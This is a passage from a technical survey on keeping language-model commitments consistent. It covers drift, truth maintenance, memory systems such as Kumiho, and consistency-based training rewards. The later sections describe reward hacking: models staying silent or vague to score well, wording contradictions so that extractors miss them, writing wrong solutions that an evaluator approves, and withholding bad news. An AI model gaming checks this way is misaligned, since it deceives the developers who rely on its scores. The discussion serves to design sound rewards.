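Geng and colleagues count every changed answer as a shift, whether or not the model had a good reason to change it, so a model that ignored all evidence would look perfectly stable. GPT-5's 73% is the highest figure in the table, but some of those changes may have been warranted because another model supplied relevant facts in those conversations.

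Some answers may also have changed by chance. The paper's main significance tests compare models and persuasion techniques with one another, so they don't show how often a model would change its answer if simply asked twice. Stated views generally moved towards the politics of the texts the model had read, which is better evidence that the texts had an effect.

Geng and colleagues came closest to separating drift from evidence by masking the sentences most similar to each survey topic. With 200 of these sentences masked, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts chosen for this test, the same share as with the full texts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, masking sometimes lowered the rate and sometimes raised it. They conclude that the general framing of the texts matters more than specific facts about the topic. But a passage about individual liberty can be a reason to change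 one's mind about gun control without resembling a sentence about guns, and they acknowledge that their method captures similarity better than relevance.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, use a different standard. They require a model's belief to change consistently with what the context adds, so a change is not automatically a failure. Ordinary answer keys mix up consistency with the ability to solve the task, so in their multiple-choice questions they count any option as correct and test whether the model's beliefs before and after the context grows are consistent with each other.

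A similar test for the migration assistant would let it choose between Friday and Monday when both dates suit the client. The assistant has drifted if it chooses Friday and later treats Monday as settled, although nothing in between gave it a reason to change.

Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematical text did improve consistency, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. Training that makes a model's beliefs steadier may therefore not make its reasoning look more consistent.

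A tester could estimate drift more directly by adding two controls to the design that Geng and colleagues used. One group of conversations would contain unrelated text between the two questions, and another would repeat the question immediately. Then

drift = share of answers changed after unrelated text − share changed on immediate repetition.

If 12% of answers change after unrelated text is added and 5% change when the question is repeated without it, about 7 percentage points are due to the extra context. A separate set of conversations should contain evidence that justifies changing the answer.

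### Truth maintenance

To decide whether a change is warranted, we need to know the reasons for the original commitment. In AGM theory, the main test is whether beliefs fit together. On the rival "foundations" view, a belief needs a reason and should be dropped when none remains.

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes programs that apply the second view by recording a justification for each belief. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program can update the beliefs that depended on it without recomputing everything.

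A justification lists the statements that together support a conclusion, and a conclusion may have several justifications. It stays in force as long as every statement in at least one of them is in force. Suppose the migration assistant has two independent reasons for M1, and the backup system has not yet reported the delay in M3:

| Label | Commitment | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The client's email asks for a Friday migration. | premise |
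| R2 | The data centre's schedule lists the migration for Friday. | premise |
| M1 | The migration is on Friday. | R1 alone, or R2 alone |
| M2 | If the migration is on Friday, the backup is finished by Thursday. | premise |
| B | The backup is finished by Thursday. | M1 and M2 together |
| E | The engineers are needed on Friday. | M1 |
| M6 | The report will be in French. | premise |

The client now explains that the email was about another project. The program withdraws R1 but keeps M1, because R2 still supports it. It also keeps B and E. A model that abandoned the Friday date here would make the mistake that Park, Lim and Choi often found in their withdrawal tests.

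If the data centre then removes the migration from its schedule, no reason is left to support M1. The program withdraws M1, then B and E, and keeps M2 and M6. A consistency check alone would have missed E, which contradicts nothing. The program does not conclude that the migration won't be on Friday. If the data centre puts the booking back, the program restores M1, B and E.

The method only works if the recorded reasons are genuine. If the data centre copied its schedule from the client's email, R2 depends on R1 and should be withdrawn if R1 is. Support can also be circular. An assistant may book engineers because the migration is on Friday, then find the booking in its notes and treat it as evidence for the date. If the program counted the booking and the date as support for each other, it would keep both even after every outside reason had been withdrawn. Doyle's algorithms therefore require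 beliefs to be well founded, meaning that their support must lead back to something outside the circle.

If M3 arrives while M1 and M2 are in force, the program can also use the records to trace the conflict to R1, R2, M2 and M3. Ordinary backtracking undoes the latest choice first, even if that choice is unrelated to the conflict, such as the decision to write the report in French. Doyle's dependency-directed backtracking goes directly to the assumptions behind the conflict. To give up M1, the program would now have to reject both R1 and R2, because either is enough to support M1.

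In *Grounded Continuation*, finding the statements affected by a withdrawal takes less than a microsecond in conversations of 13 to 2,000 turns. The method finds every statement affected, directly or indirectly, if it has the correct dependencies. Getting those dependencies from ordinary conversation is the difficult part.

### Finding the dependencies

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) presents Tether, which uses a model to extract justifications from dialogue. The model receives only part of the memory at a time, so it may fail to link a new statement to a reason recorded much earlier.

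*TRACE* (2026) describes a two-stage search in which a model first lists older statements that a new observation might affect, then a second stage checks whether treating each one as current would conflict with the new evidence. For example, changing a trip's destination may invalidate a recommendation made for the old one, but talking about trains does not invalidate the existing itinerary. Both stages rely on a model's judgement, so the system may miss some dependencies.

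A cautious system that suspends everything that depends on a changed source would suspend the Friday plans when the client withdraws the email, even though the data centre's schedule still supports them. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, along with any unfinished checks. A system with these records can recheck the remaining support and restore plans that are still sound, though this requires extra searching.

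The records can also show how reliable each link is. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests distinguishing verified support from loose associations and unknown dependencies. An assistant could then act immediately when verified support disappears, and recheck the evidence when the link was only a guess.

### Kumiho's revision rules

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Young Bin Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory system based on belief revision theory. Each subject in the memory has a chain of revisions that nobody can edit, and a movable tag marks the current one. The contents of the tagged revisions make up the belief base. For example, if a client moves a migration to Monday, the system adds a revision with the new date, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag to it.

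Other links record dependencies, so a search can list the engineers' booking as something to reconsider. These links contain less information than Doyle's justifications. If M1 has dependency links to R1 and R2, the links don't show whether it needs both or either is enough. Kumiho can flag M1 when R1 no longer holds, but a model or a person has to decide whether to keep M1.

Park gives proofs of the success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality postulates, adapted to belief bases, and of Hansson's relevance and core-retainment postulates. The two AGM postulates about learning statements together remain open, because proving them would require an entrenchment ranking or something equivalent.

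Kumiho deliberately violates recovery. Suppose one revision contains the migration date, the start time and the name of the engineer on duty. If the assistant gives up the date, the whole revision loses its tag. Accepting the date again creates a new revision with only the date, so the time and the name don't come back. Park argues that they shouldn't come back automatically, since the old revision is still in the archive and a user can restore it by moving the tag. This makes the restoration deliberate and leaves a record.

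The proofs cover only simple ground facts, each consisting of an item, a property and a value, such as "migration – date – Friday". Park chose this restriction partly because description logics, which many knowledge graphs use, cannot in general satisfy the AGM postulates. But in Kumiho's logic, two different facts never contradict each other. It cannot express the rule that a migration has only one date, so "migration – date – Friday" and "migration – date – Monday" count as consistent. M1 to M6 would also count as consistent if the system stored each as separate text, even though M4 and M5 contradict each other.

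This makes the consistency result much weaker than it sounds and conflicts with the proof of vacuity. If Friday and Monday are compatible, vacuity requires the system to keep Friday when it accepts Monday. Kumiho instead replaces Friday, as a user would want.

The proofs of relevance and core-retainment have a different flaw. Suppose a single revision records both the Friday date and the report's language, French. Giving up the date removes both, although the language never helped to imply the date. Both postulates forbid this loss. Park treats facts as connected if they share a revision, but the postulates require a logical connection. Storing one fact per revision, which Kumiho allows, avoids the problem.

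Contraction also does not handle conclusions that follow from several revisions together. If the assistant gives up "the backup is finished by Thursday" but keeps M1 and M2, M1 and M2 together still imply that statement. Park deliberately excludes such cases because handling them would require the system to work out logical consequences.

### What Kumiho's tests measure

Kumiho passed all 49 of its automated compliance tests, which cover the seven postulates that Park claims to prove. Each test creates a small graph, changes it and checks the result. This is useful evidence that the software performs the intended operations, but the tests don't cover what an assistant says afterwards. They also don't resolve the counterexamples above, which concern what the operations are supposed to do.

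The recall results come from separate benchmarks. In LoCoMo-Plus, each question depends on an earlier remark that shares little vocabulary with it. For example, a question about enjoying new desserts may depend on a decision months earlier to give up sugar. Kumiho retrieved at least one relevant memory for 395 of 401 questions, and GPT-4o's answers were judged correct 93.3% of the time. The benchmark's developers repeated the evaluation and got a score in the mid-80s. That is well above the best published baseline of 45.7%, although the baselines were not rerun under the same conditions.

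Park's company sells the graph server as a cloud service, so the outside result is safer to use. Neither figure shows that an assistant's statements remain coherent over a long interaction. The questions in LoCoMo, the older benchmark that Park also uses, do not require the system to notice contradictions or update whatever depends on a revised claim. Park describes a test that combines recall with correct revision as the critical missing evaluation.

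An example from the live system suggests what such a test might find. A user said their favourite colour was blue, then changed it to black two days later. The tag moved correctly, but a search for "favorite color" still ranked the old revision first. The formal belief base contained the right answer, but the assistant relied on an instruction in its prompt to prefer newer memories.

### When memories go stale

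Drift is an unwarranted change, but an assistant can also fail to change when it should. *STALE* tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without mentioning it. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark asks about each scenario in three ways:

1. It asks directly whether the old memory still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
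2. It assumes that the old memory holds, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
3. It asks for help that depends on the change, for example a plan for commuting this week.

Half the scenarios change a fact directly, such as the city someone lives in after a move. In the other half, a change to one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first kind of scenario, then the second.

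| System | Asked directly | False assumption | Needs the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but often accepted the same memory when a question assumed it was still true. A user who writes "since the migration is on Friday, when should the engineers arrive?" may therefore get an arrival time based on a date the client has already changed.

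LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, both running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. LightMem often retrieved the new evidence, but this didn't ensure that the model used it. When a question contained a false assumption and the new evidence was among the retrieved memories, 99% of the answers were still wrong. The trouble began when the new evidence arrived and LightMem recalled three memories to compare with it. The old memory was among the three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old memories for an update.

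When new information arrives, CUPMEM, a prototype built for the same study, can keep an old memory, retire it, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. It also searches related subjects that the change might affect. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro when an answer needed the new fact and the question gave no hint of a change, so updating the stored memories does not ensure that a model will apply the update.

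Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a desert scorpion indoors and into a boot. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling, so an assistant could sensibly ask. Still, a few doubtful scenarios cannot explain the near-zero scores on false assumptions.

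*STALE* examines one change at a time, but a long-running agent's memory must stay correct through many changes. Checking each record separately does not ensure this. Suppose the system deletes R2 to save space because M1 already has a reason in R1. Every remaining record is accurate, but when the client withdraws R1, the assistant will wrongly give up the Friday date. Rules for forgetting must therefore account for later revisions, as must rules for adding and retrieving memories. Kumiho reduces this risk by archiving old revisions, and its automatic clean-up stops before retiring more than half the memories it examines in one run.

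### What an external store cannot guarantee

A perfectly maintained store affects the assistant's answers only if the model uses it. In 21 of Kumiho's 27 failures on LoCoMo-Plus, the model was given the right memory but ignored it or made up details around it. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour. An assistant may therefore store Monday but plan for Friday, and a user who inspects only the store would not notice.

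Errors can also arise when statements are recorded. Kumiho relies on a model to choose the name and wording of each entry, and the model can give the same belief different names at different times. If the assistant files Friday under "migration-date" and Monday under "cutover-day", the system treats them as separate subjects and keeps both dates in force. No revision rule can fix this until the two names are linked to the same event.

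Summaries create a similar problem when they drop conditions. "The migration is on Friday if the client approves" may become "the migration is on Friday", which makes a conditional plan a firm commitment. If the client then refuses, the program has no record that the date depended on approval. *PACMI* notes that repeated rewriting by language models can introduce further errors. Keeping a link to the original message helps, as long as the message still exists and the assistant checks it before taking any action that depends on the missing condition.

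If a request arrives during an update, the assistant may combine the new Monday date with an old summary that still lists Friday. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* proposes version numbers and markers for unfinished updates, so that affected tasks can wait while unrelated work continues. The assistant could then delay the engineers' booking and keep writing the report in French.

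Any of these steps can fail, so a tester should check the assistant's answers and actions as well as the store. Testing each step separately would show whether a wrong date came from a bad entry, a missed update, a failed search or a model that didn't use the correct record.

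## Using consistency measures as training targets

Training a model on a consistency score changes the model in whatever way raises the score. If the measure gives a perfect score for saying nothing, for example, the model can learn to say nothing most of the time. Such a flaw rarely matters when developers use the score only as a metric, because the score then has no effect on what the model says.

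Developers can train on a score in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer its score as a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score is a smooth formula in the model's own probabilities, developers can use it as a loss and adjust the model's parameters to lower it. *Position* (2026) notes that current training mostly treats each input separately. Consistency is a relation between several outputs, so the paper argues for objectives that score the outputs together.

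### What training needs from a measure

Scoring has to be fast. If the model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one pass requires 8,000 scores. A measure that took a minute per store would need more than five days on one machine.

The score should also change when the model improves a little. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Suppose only a perfectly consistent transcript earns a reward, and the model produces one 2% of the time. About 85% of groups of eight would contain no success (0.98^8) and so would not help the model improve.

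Training on long interactions also requires deciding which statements deserve credit or blame. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) points out that when each episode gets only one reward, every step receives the same delayed signal, which gets noisier as episodes get longer. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* adds that once an agent's beliefs drift from the true state of the problem, errors compound and training credits the wrong steps.

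One remedy is to penalize each new statement by the increase in repair cost it causes, but this can discourage the assistant from reporting bad news. If the migration assistant makes M1 to M6 in order, M3 and M5 each receive a penalty of 1. M3 reports that the backup will be late. If that is true, the assistant is penalized for a correct report and can avoid the penalty by withholding it. It is safer to score the store after the assistant has had a chance to withdraw something, so that it receives no penalty for reporting the delay and dropping the Friday date.

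Finally, the model must not be able to raise the score without becoming more useful. The table shows how well the main families of measures meet all four requirements, assuming a program has already extracted the commitments as formulas.

| Measure | Cost | Credit for particular statements | Response to small improvements | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conflicts | high if there are many conflicts | yes, through the list of conflicts | good, but repetition inflates it | say less |
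| Repair cost | usually low | partial, because repairs can tie | uneven | say less, or join claims with "and" |
| Blame values | high | yes | good | avoid claims that many others depend on |
| Contradictory atoms (contension) | usually low | subjects only | poor once a subject is in dispute | say less |
| Probabilistic violation | low for small groups of statements | yes, for each probability | smooth | give low probabilities, or 50% to everything |
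| Postulate violations | several conversations per test | shows which change was faulty | pass or fail | discard old commitments |

Repair cost is the best starting point for a reward, because a solver can compute it quickly and its meaning is clear. However, some real improvements don't change it. Withdrawing M8 from the store of eight statements, for example, resolves the server conflict but leaves the repair cost at 2. A developer could add a small penalty for the number of conflicts, which falls from 3 to 2 when M8 is withdrawn. The developer would first merge restatements so that repetition doesn't inflate the count.

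Blame values are more useful for debugging than for training, because a penalty on blame would discourage true statements on which several plans depend, such as a confirmed date. A penalty on postulate violations would fail to discourage bad behavior, because an assistant that deletes everything in its store commits none. The rates of excess and missed retraction are better targets, because measuring them identifies which statements the model wrongly dropped or kept.

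### An illustrative reward

Here is a made-up reward, for illustration only. A test asks the migration assistant eight questions and supplies some new information along the way. If the assistant answers a of the questions, its answers have a repair cost of r, and it misses m required revisions, then

reward = a/8 − r/8 − m/8.

The first term is coverage. The last column of the table shows a reward that uses only the repair cost.

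| Assistant | Answered | Repair cost | Missed revisions | Reward | Consistency-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, with some conflicts | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Answers one question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Answers everything consistently, but keeps two outdated answers | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the consistency-only reward, the nearly silent assistant and the outdated one tie for first, and the assistant that answered every question and made every required revision comes last. Outdated answers, such as the engineers' Friday booking after the migration has moved, can still be perfectly consistent.

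The combined reward never discourages guessing. An extra answer adds 1/8 for coverage and raises the repair cost by at most one, so the assistant loses nothing by making something up. If the penalty for repair cost is doubled, an extra answer increases the expected reward only if its chance of raising the repair cost is below one half. The doubled penalty also lowers the first assistant's reward to 0.5. Neither version of the reward measures whether the answers are true.

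A published reward for agents in text-based games has a similar structure. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a language model compares the agent's new list of beliefs with its latest observation and computes

score = (new facts recorded / all new facts) × (1 − outdated beliefs / all beliefs).

An agent that records three of four new facts and leaves one of its ten beliefs outdated scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. An agent can raise the second factor by padding its list of beliefs, because one outdated belief among a hundred only lowers that factor to 0.99. Without a penalty for excess retraction, the formula would also give a perfect score to an agent that erased its old beliefs and kept only the latest observation.

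### Rewarding correct updates

The strongest evidence that training can improve how models change their commitments comes from Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark BeliefTrack has two kinds of puzzle. In Rule Discovery, the model sees triples of numbers labelled yes or no and lists the candidate rules that still fit. Suppose the candidates are "ascending order", "sum greater than 10" and "range at most 5". If (4, 5, 6) and (1, 2, 9) are both labelled yes, the first two rules remain. If a correction then changes the second label to no, the model should drop both and restore the third. Circuit Diagnosis works the same way, with possible faults in place of rules and instrument readings in place of labelled triples.

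BeliefTrack records three kinds of failure:

- Failed stay: the model gets the list wrong after redundant evidence that should leave it unchanged.
- Failed update: the model gets the list wrong after a correction.
- Failed isolation: the model gets the list right, but fails when someone adds an irrelevant remark, such as a confident assertion that a wrong rule is correct.

A program works out the correct list at every turn, so scoring takes almost no compute. The reward is the number of candidate rules that appear in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has two rules and the model gives only one of them, the reward is 1/2. An empty list gets zero, so the model gains nothing by abstaining. Each training example covers a single turn, which simplifies credit assignment.

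Xu and colleagues trained two models on each puzzle separately, using only stay and update cases. The table shows the percentage of cases that the newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed. A case counts as failed if the model fails any of three attempts. The prompt included instructions for tracking evidence and handling corrections.

| Puzzle and failure | Untrained | With prompt | Trained on the same puzzle | Trained on the other puzzle |
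|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rules, update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Rules, isolation | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuits, stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Circuits, update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Circuits, isolation | 95.4 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 34.9 |

Training reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9% across both models and all the tests, including those on the other puzzle. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed.

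Partial credit contributed to this. When Xu and colleagues rewarded only exactly correct lists, training on Rule Discovery reduced Qwen3.5-9B's average failure rate from 65.3% to 31.1%. With partial credit, the rate fell to 18.1% instead. For the older Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 98.0% to 24.9% with exact matching and to 15.2% with partial credit.

The transfer between puzzles is encouraging, because Park, Lim and Choi found that fine-tuning on withdrawn support transferred little to other datasets. But the two BeliefTrack puzzles are very similar, since in both the model has to identify the candidates that fit the evidence and is told explicitly about corrections. The isolation results for Qwen3.5-9B also come from only 43 cases per puzzle.

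The reward is also stricter than a consistency measure, because it compares the model's list with the correct one. A model whose answers agreed with each other but not with the evidence would score badly. This makes the reward hard to game, but it limits the method to tasks in which a program can work out what the evidence supports. A developer could build such tasks from dates, dependencies and access rights, which are practical to express as formulas.

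### Training against drift

Training can also target drift directly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, with its earlier answers in view. This is predictive resampling. No new evidence arrives, so the model's probabilities should not move in a predictable direction. If θₙ is its probability for an option after n answers, coherence requires

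E[θₙ₊ₖ given the first n answers] = θₙ.

An assistant violates this condition if it gives Friday a probability of 70% now but would give it 55% on average after five more of its own answers.

Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The model was fine-tuned to make its early predictions match its later ones, using a loss that treats the later prediction as a fixed target and penalises the earlier one for differing from it. Training on commonsense questions greatly reduced drift on three benchmarks for both this model and OLMo-3-7B.

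The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent. Seed answers are answers the model gave separately beforehand, which the researchers added to the prompt.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers, untrained | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers, untrained, five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Trained, five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

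Without seed answers, the untrained model's repeated answers were much less accurate than its direct ones. This is a concern for the method because its loss uses later predictions as the target. With seed answers, the trained model was about as accurate as direct answering, but the main comparison doesn't include the trained model without them. Its confidence matched its accuracy better than direct answering's did on all three benchmarks when it had five seed answers, but worse on two of them when it had only one.

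The paper notes that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct, so a drift penalty needs to be paired with a reward for accuracy.

### Logical rules as a loss

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a logical rule holds, treating the statements in it as independent. M2 (if the migration is on Friday, f, the backup is finished by Thursday, b) fails only if f is true and b is false. If the assistant gives f a probability of 0.9 and b a probability of 0.3, M2 holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the loss is 0.99. Raising b to 0.4 lowers the loss to 0.78, and lowering f to 0.8 lowers it to 0.82. The loss therefore responds to small changes in either probability and shows how much each contributes.

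It can also fall to zero if the model denies f. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, prevent this by adding known facts to the rules during training. They used BeliefBank's facts and rules about animals and plants. The table shows how different kinds of training affected Llama-2-7B's scores, which range from 0 to 1. "Reverse" tests whether a model that accepts "if A then B" also reasons from "not B" to "not A".

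| Training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Negation | Implication | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Facts and implication rules | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| All of these together | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implications made the model almost perfect on them, but it then gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. The model did well throughout only when it was trained on both implications and negations. A developer who trains on one consistency measure should therefore keep checking the others.

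Results for a smaller model, Macaw-Large, show that a single measure can be misleading. After ordinary training on a limited set of facts, the model labelled nearly everything false and its F1 fell to 0.03, yet its implication score was 0.72. That score counts only rules whose first part the model labels true, so few rules counted. Training on the same facts with the semantic loss gave an F1 of 0.96 and an implication score of 0.99. Both figures were 0.91 for ConCoRD, which uses a solver to repair answers each time. With 75% of the available facts, ordinary training did as well as the semantic loss.

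Preparing a small rule and computing its loss took about 2.5 milliseconds, although doing this is very hard in general. Llama-2-7B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 after the combined training, although Calanzone and colleagues report no harm to fluency. They warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent.

### Removing contradictions from training data

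A developer can also use consistency to clean the training data, without rewarding the model for being consistent. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to human judgements about which of two summaries is better. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The first three preferences form a cycle. The paper's method, REPAIR, scores each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. A gets 1/3, B and C get 0, and D gets −1. REPAIR then replaces the original comparisons with those that follow from this ranking, so C no longer beats A.

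Liu and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels in a dataset to simulate noise, then trained Llama-3-8B on different versions of it. In the table, transitivity is the share of groups of five summaries whose comparisons contain no cycle. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Same choice in either order | Consistent under negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
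| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| After REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| After REPAIR, with negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the gain in transitivity came from ordinary training on the noisy comparisons. REPAIR added a few points, but it also doubled the amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cleaning itself helped. Agreement with people did not improve. As in the tests with logical rules, the model handled negation better only after training on negation.

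Transitivity would also be a poor reward by itself. If the items always appear in the same order, a model that always chooses the first item is perfectly transitive. In another test, Mistral-7B had a transitivity of 95.1% but made the same choice in both orders only 59.9% of the time.

### Learning to predict the score

If a measure is too slow to compute during training, a neural network can learn to estimate it. *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* tests this on the number of conflicts and the number of atoms that occur in conflicting statements. The researchers generated collections of 1,000 random stores, computed the exact scores with a solver, and trained small networks to predict them. For each store, the input was a list of ones and zeros showing which formulas it contained.

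For stores with up to nine atoms and fifteen formulas, the average error was about 0.58 conflicts, and the largest true value was 33. A store must be consistent if no atom appears both plain and negated, and marking such stores helped reduce the error from 0.68. The tables for the two measures contain identical errors in four of the nine settings, which looks like a copying mistake, so the exact figures need some caution.

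An error of this size is a problem for training, though it may be acceptable for finding the worst stores in a large collection. Resolving a single conflict changes the true score by 1, so the error can hide much of the improvement. The input also contains nothing about what a formula means, so the network has no basis for judging what a commitment conflicts with if that commitment never appeared in the training data. A model in training would produce many such commitments, and might learn to make the ones whose conflicts the network underestimates.

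On larger stores, computing the learned score took less time than running the solver. But solvers are already fast enough for a reward based on repair cost on stores of this size, and the network doesn't speed up extraction.

### Consistent falsehood

Rewarding agreement can make a model consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers a question with Monday 45% of the time, Friday 35% and Saturday 20%, and Friday is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer pushes that answer's probability towards 1. Here the model would come to answer Monday almost every time, and its accuracy on this question would fall from 35% towards zero.

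Rewarding a model for agreement among its answers can also make them collapse across different questions. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model this way on 64 questions with ten options each, and the model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions.

Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting outputs should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its descriptions of its own rules match its behaviour. If the model says it refuses a kind of request but complies, training can make it either refuse or describe a more permissive rule. Both changes earn the reward, but they have very different effects on safety.

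Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, provide the broadest evidence. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers. Over several hundred runs, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test) fell in 63% of cases. Sycophancy, here meaning confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, fell in only 25%. Africa and Mani suggest that attempts at reward hacking vary, while sycophantic answers are similar across attempts, so rewarding agreement reinforces them.

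Agreement explains only part of these results. Training models on single answers of their own, without selecting for agreement, also reduced reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged. In Llama models, sycophancy increased by about 20 percentage points on average in versions without instruction training and hardly at all in versions with it. The experiments also used deliberately corrupted models and rewarded agreement between related answers, which is not the same as keeping a commitment store consistent. The results still support Africa and Mani's advice to correct sycophancy before consistency training and to test for misbehaviour again afterwards.

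The most direct safeguard is to reward consistency only when the answer is also correct. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) does this for questions about videos and mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the final answers more accurate but less consistent with the model's written reasoning. The combined reward improved consistency and raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics. If there is no answer key, a developer can put confirmed dates and tool reports in the store as fixed entries, so the assistant can't become consistent by contradicting them.

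### Stubbornness and vagueness

Consistency training could teach an assistant never to change its mind, since that would keep it from contradicting itself. There is little direct evidence that this happens, and BeliefTrack shows that it is avoidable. Failed stays and failed updates fell together because the training included both cases where the assistant should keep its belief and cases where it should change it.

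Every irrelevant remark in BeliefTrack's isolation test favours a wrong answer, so a model could pass by ignoring all informal remarks. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback. A better test would also include casual remarks that carry evidence, such as "I misread the meter earlier".

Vagueness is a more immediate danger, because Mohammad and Hasan found a small model that already scored well on coherence by abstaining. A coverage term penalises silence but may miss an evasive answer. For example, "The migration should happen towards the end of the week" counts as an answer but is compatible with Thursday, Friday and Saturday. *CLARity* (2025) addresses this in multiple-choice questions by using a second model to identify which options the reasoning endorses. The reward includes a penalty if there is no clear judgement or if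 the judgement differs from the final answer. For the migration, a developer could ask for a specific date and count anything else as no answer. When the evidence leaves the date open, the assistant should still be free to say that it doesn't know, so the test needs some questions for which that is the correct response.

### Statements shaped to the checker

If a language model supplies the reward, training can teach the assistant to exploit that model's mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

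*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which a model raises its score by adding phrases that praise its own output. The developers' remedies include basing part of the reward on fixed rules that such phrases cannot influence.

With a commitment store, the assistant can exploit the extractor even if a solver checks consistency perfectly. Extractors such as Claimify drop ambiguous sentences, so an assistant that worded its contradictions ambiguously enough would escape any penalty. Treating answers the extractor cannot interpret as missing answers would remove this advantage.

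Developers should also keep a second extractor that isn't used in training, and have people compare some of the stores with the original transcripts. If the repair cost falls when measured with the training extractor but not with the second one, the assistant has probably learned to phrase its statements to suit the checker.
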